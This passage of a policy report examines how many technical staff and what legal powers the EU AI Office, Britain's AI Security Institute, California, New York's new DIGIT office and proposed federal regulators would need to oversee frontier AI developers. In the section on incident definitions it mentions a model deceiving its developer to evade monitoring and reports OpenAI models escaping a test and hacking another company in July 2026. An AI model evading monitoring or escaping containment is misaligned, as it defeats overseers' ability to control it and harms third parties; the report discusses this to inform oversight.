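Others read the law more broadly. Regnier insisted that the Act was "fully enforced" when a journalist asked about the incidents, and Stan reported in August that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A practical argument also supports the Commission. A company that sells a model in Europe has to explain how it assessed and reduced the risks. Much of that work happened before the sale, so officials can hardly judge it without asking about earlier versions.

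The argument fails for a model that a company never sells and uses only for its own research. Such a model could be the company's most capable, and no one outside might know it exists. The company may then be legally entitled to refuse a request for access. Whether the Office has 40 people or 160 makes little difference, and the courts or legislators will have to settle whether the company must grant access.

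### The UK institute has testers but cannot compel

Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The AI Office's safety unit had a little over 40 people in June 2026, and a majority of them had technical backgrounds. The institute therefore probably had two to four times as many technical staff as the unit.

The institute has an advantage in hiring because it can pay above normal civil service rates and recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It also started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

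But the institute enforces no law, so it can't demand a model report, fine a developer for hiding an incident or order anyone to withdraw a model. It tests what companies let it test, much as METR does, though with public money and more people. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that many of the institute's staff may work only on advanced models even though they aren't part of a regulatory system, and that he found it hard to understand why the AI Office was much less ambitious. The comparison makes Britain look a little better than it should, since some of the 250 would be doing legal work if they had the AI Office's job.

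The EU would gain more from copying how the institute hires than from matching its size. Dropping the citizenship rule for technical posts and setting a separate pay scale for them would widen the field of candidates before the 2027 recruitment begins. At twice the current top salary, 20 senior specialists would cost about $4.8 million a year, roughly half the €9 million contract, and the Office would keep their knowledge after the contract ended.

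## What American states and a federal regulator could check

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI, so developers' main American duties come from state laws in California and New York. Both states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Both laws provide for officials to check whether a company did what its framework promised, but neither puts anyone in charge of judging whether those promises are good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

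### Who reads the reports in California

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers publish their frameworks on their own websites. They report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Every three months, developers also send the office their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

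The attorney general can seek civil penalties. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes, however, that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Outside researchers therefore can't compare what a company told the state with what it told the public.

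An emergency agency knows how to mobilise hospitals and police, so it is a sensible place to send a warning that someone has used a model to make a pathogen. It is less suited to judging whether the developer's tests should have revealed the danger a year earlier.

California may soon need people who can make that judgement. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system of independent safety audits for AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Private auditors would do most of the work, but the state would still have to recognise a poor audit. Its record with refineries is not encouraging, since its refinery inspection unit had 2 inspectors and 8 vacancies even though the industry paid for the posts.

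### New York's office for AI

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an early version in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed a replacement that is closer to California's law. Some commentary still describes the earlier version and a yearly audit, which the final text doesn't require.

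Both states now use the same thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The act creates an office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that, before the final text existed, Hochul indicated in a press release that the office would evaluate whether developers complied with their safety protocols and publish its findings every year.

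The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives DIGIT a smaller job. The office must review the incident reports that developers submit. It also collects summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months, but the reporting rules don't require it to review those summaries or the frameworks. From January 2028 it must write a yearly report for the governor and leading legislators. The report must combine and anonymise incident information, so a legislator may learn that there were six incidents but not that one company had five of them.

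Large developers also have to file a disclosure statement every two years, which covers their names, addresses, owners and contacts but not their safety. DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing it. For more serious violations, such as a company breaking its own framework, the attorney general has to sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

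The sections on reporting, disclosure and penalties give DIGIT no right to enter a company's offices, examine its records or test its models. Pozza and colleagues don't list such a power in their summary of the law either, but they do describe a power to make rules, including rules that require more information after an incident.

This power could be useful because the act requires little in the first report. A developer has 72 hours to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to add anything later. The EU AI Office was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for basic facts four months after the attack on Hugging Face. New York could set such questions in advance and give companies a fixed number of weeks to answer them.

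### Lawyers first

Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously headed compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November.

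A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act, led by Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division. Hiring was still under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will also work on online scams, privacy, AI-generated intimate images, and chatbots that talk to children or to people considering suicide. Those cases have identifiable victims and could easily take up most of a small team's time.

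Beginning with lawyers makes sense if most cases will be about missing documents or false statements. But the state also needs people who understand the tests developers run, and it may find some at a new research centre, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. The centre will test frontier systems and train safety experts, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). It has a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others.

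At METR's top salary, including overheads, that would pay for a team of five for nearly five years. The training could be more useful than the tests, since METR says it can't find enough qualified people at any salary. However, the act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to their models. The centre can test what the public can use, but it will depend on companies' goodwill for anything else.

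### How much a generalist can check

Some promises in a framework are easy to check. If a developer changes its framework significantly, New York gives it 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. Enforcing that deadline takes no special expertise. Hochul has said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. An official could test one much like a shutdown valve on an oil platform, by asking the company to turn a model off and timing how long it takes.

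Other promises are harder to check. Suppose a framework commits the company to "rigorous" testing for biological risks before each release. A lawyer can confirm when a test was run but not whether it was rigorous, so even checking whether a company followed its framework sometimes takes an expert.

The penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises 40 days of testing by outside biologists breaks its framework if they work for 30, but it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate" testing. New York requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer sets its danger thresholds and reduces risks, so officials could object to vague wording. They would have to know how much detail is useful and be willing to argue about it before anything has gone wrong.

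Another provision could indirectly bring the question of adequacy into court. It bars developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company called its safeguards strong, the attorney general could argue that it had no reasonable basis for saying so. METR's October review of Anthropic suggests that such a case would be difficult. METR thought the company's report was far from adequate but agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was low, so both sides could have quoted the review.

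Officials may also need expertise to find out that an incident happened. Under New York's definition, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If a model escaped from a test and hacked another company in 2027, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, the developer might argue that it had nothing to report. To dispute this, DIGIT would need the technical records and someone to interpret them.

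The table roughly estimates the staff needed for each task. It assumes that eight companies qualify as large developers, fewer than the 15 assumed for the EU because the American thresholds are higher. As before, it also assumes that each official has 125 working days a year for examinations.

| Task | Days per company a year | Officials needed for 8 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything the company files or publishes | 25 | 2 |
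| Check at the company whether it follows its framework | 100 | 7 |
| Judge adequacy by evaluating two new models in depth | 200 | 13 |
| Judge adequacy by evaluating six new models in depth | 600 | 39 |

New York's law clearly requires only part of the work in the first row, which two good generalists could do. The attorney general would need something closer to the second row to prove that a company had broken its framework in a way that didn't show in its documents. Whistleblowers could reduce that work by telling officials where to look, and Spangler reports that James's office has publicised a portal for them. Nobody in either state has a duty to do the work in the last two rows.

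Money shouldn't be the obstacle in New York. The department must divide the cost of administering the act among the large developers, and that provision sets no maximum. A staff of 21 could do the work in the first three rows. At about $225,000 per post, roughly what a position costs at the nuclear regulator, that staff would cost each of the eight companies about $590,000 a year. If every official earned METR's top salary, each company would pay about $3.3 million, still less than 1 percent of the revenue of the smallest large developer. But companies could reasonably object to paying for evaluations that the act doesn't require the office to make.

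### What carries over from banking

Some of the department's experience supervising banks is relevant to this work. It enforces a cybersecurity regulation, so it already deals with how companies manage technical risks. According to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*, a top New York regulator has told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful AI model may be a reason to update their risk assessments. This is the same idea as reviewing changes at a chemical plant. If an official has asked a bank when it noticed a new threat, who reassessed the risk and what they changed, that official can ask an AI developer similar questions.

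If criminals used a model to break into several New York banks, the department might also be able to compare the banks' reports with what the developer had written about its safeguards. California's Office of Emergency Services does not regulate a comparable group of companies.

Other parts of a bank examiner's knowledge won't help much. Some borrowers default every year, so examiners can compare a bank's forecasts with its losses and learn which forecasting methods work. Regulators can't learn in the same way whether a danger threshold for AI is too high, because there has been no series of AI catastrophes. Bank examiners can also read the loan files, whereas the RAISE Act mostly gives DIGIT summaries. The department could become good at spotting careless management and still be unable to judge a test of whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons.

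### What the federal bills assume

Several federal proposals would make somebody responsible for judging adequacy, and the FRONTIER Act gives the most detail about who. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced it in July, as MLex's *US House lawmakers introduce law to establish oversight of advanced AI* (2026) reports. Trahan has since revised it, but the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still the clearest example of legislation that separates the two tasks.

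Under that text, a large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it followed its own framework. The auditor would need experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, but the developer would choose the auditor and could pay it, as polluting plants chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old rules.

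A different organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, but only for the largest developers, those that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The organisation would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, it would have to describe its methods and its staff's technical qualifications, and show that it was independent of the industry.

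The Under Secretary could license an organisation only after finding every element of its plan adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and set minimum requirements for frameworks. So within six months of the law's passage, the government would need people who could tell a good test from a bad one. By comparison, even an experienced engineer takes about two years to qualify as a nuclear inspector.

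The July text also requires evaluators to make an unusually hard judgment, because it defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A virologist can estimate how much a model would help a terrorist, but may not know how much it would speed up medical research. Virologists also aren't trained to weigh that benefit against a small chance of thousands of deaths. Two excellent evaluators could therefore agree on every test result but disagree about whether the model passed.

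An evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This is a good incentive, but disasters are rare. A careless evaluator might keep its licence for years before one happened, and federal staff would have to repeat some of its work to detect the carelessness sooner.

The other proposals would need different kinds of public staff. Transformer's December summary, *The strongest AI bills yet*, covers the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

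The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator that reviewed models thoroughly would need about 39 evaluators if eight companies each released six models a year. If it could fill only half of those posts, companies would have to wait or officials would have to approve models they had barely examined. Companies would lose money while they waited, so officials would probably face strong pressure to approve.

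The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. METR has six evaluators at Anthropic, and putting six at each of eight companies would take 48, more than METR's whole staff. The government evaluators could watch managers make decisions, which no American official can do under the state laws. They might also grow too close to the company, so the regulator would need replacements to rotate them.

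Anthropic circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have a difficult job under this draft, though it might seem to require the fewest of them. Without licensing, they would have to judge the quality of each evaluator's report themselves. They would also need evidence strong enough to persuade a judge while the company's scientists testified against them.

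The Commerce Department has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. StateScoop reports that another discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for it. That would cover about 440 posts at $225,000 each, or about 80 people at METR's top salary with overheads. Both numbers are well above the 40 or so people in the EU AI Office's safety unit. But Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget decision, and the centre would have to hire from the same small group of experts as METR, the AI companies and the states.

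### Two states reading the same framework

California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If each state hired 21 people to check these documents, 42 officials would be examining the same eight companies. Ten states doing the same would need 210 officials, six times METR's staff. States are already short of people for simpler AI work. StateScoop describes a survey of state technology officials in which 75 percent named insufficient staffing as a major challenge, although most of them manage the government's own use of AI rather than oversee developers.

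The states can reduce duplication by sharing what they receive. DIGIT may send incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and California's officials have a similar power to share incident reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general opt in to receiving certain reports and referrals.

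Several states could pay for one team of technical evaluators and keep their own lawyers to enforce their own laws. This would be better than only sharing reports, because the results of a test for biological risk don't help an office that lacks the expertise to judge them. The new centre in New York could become the shared team if other states contributed and developers had to give it access.

Some duplication is still worth paying for. Canada's regional rail offices worked under the same law, but the Quebec office didn't follow up its audits, while the office overseeing New Brunswick Southern did. A second regulator can act when the first neglects its work or loses staff, as OSHA has. Two or three teams assessing the same framework without seeing each other's conclusions would also be enough to produce some of the first good evidence on how often experts agree.

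The states also have to recruit while the federal government is trying to limit their powers. President Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. An engineer thinking of leaving an AI company for DIGIT has to consider that a court or Congress could end the job within a few years. A shared team of evaluators would be a safer choice, because a new federal regulator would need the same skills and could hire the whole team.
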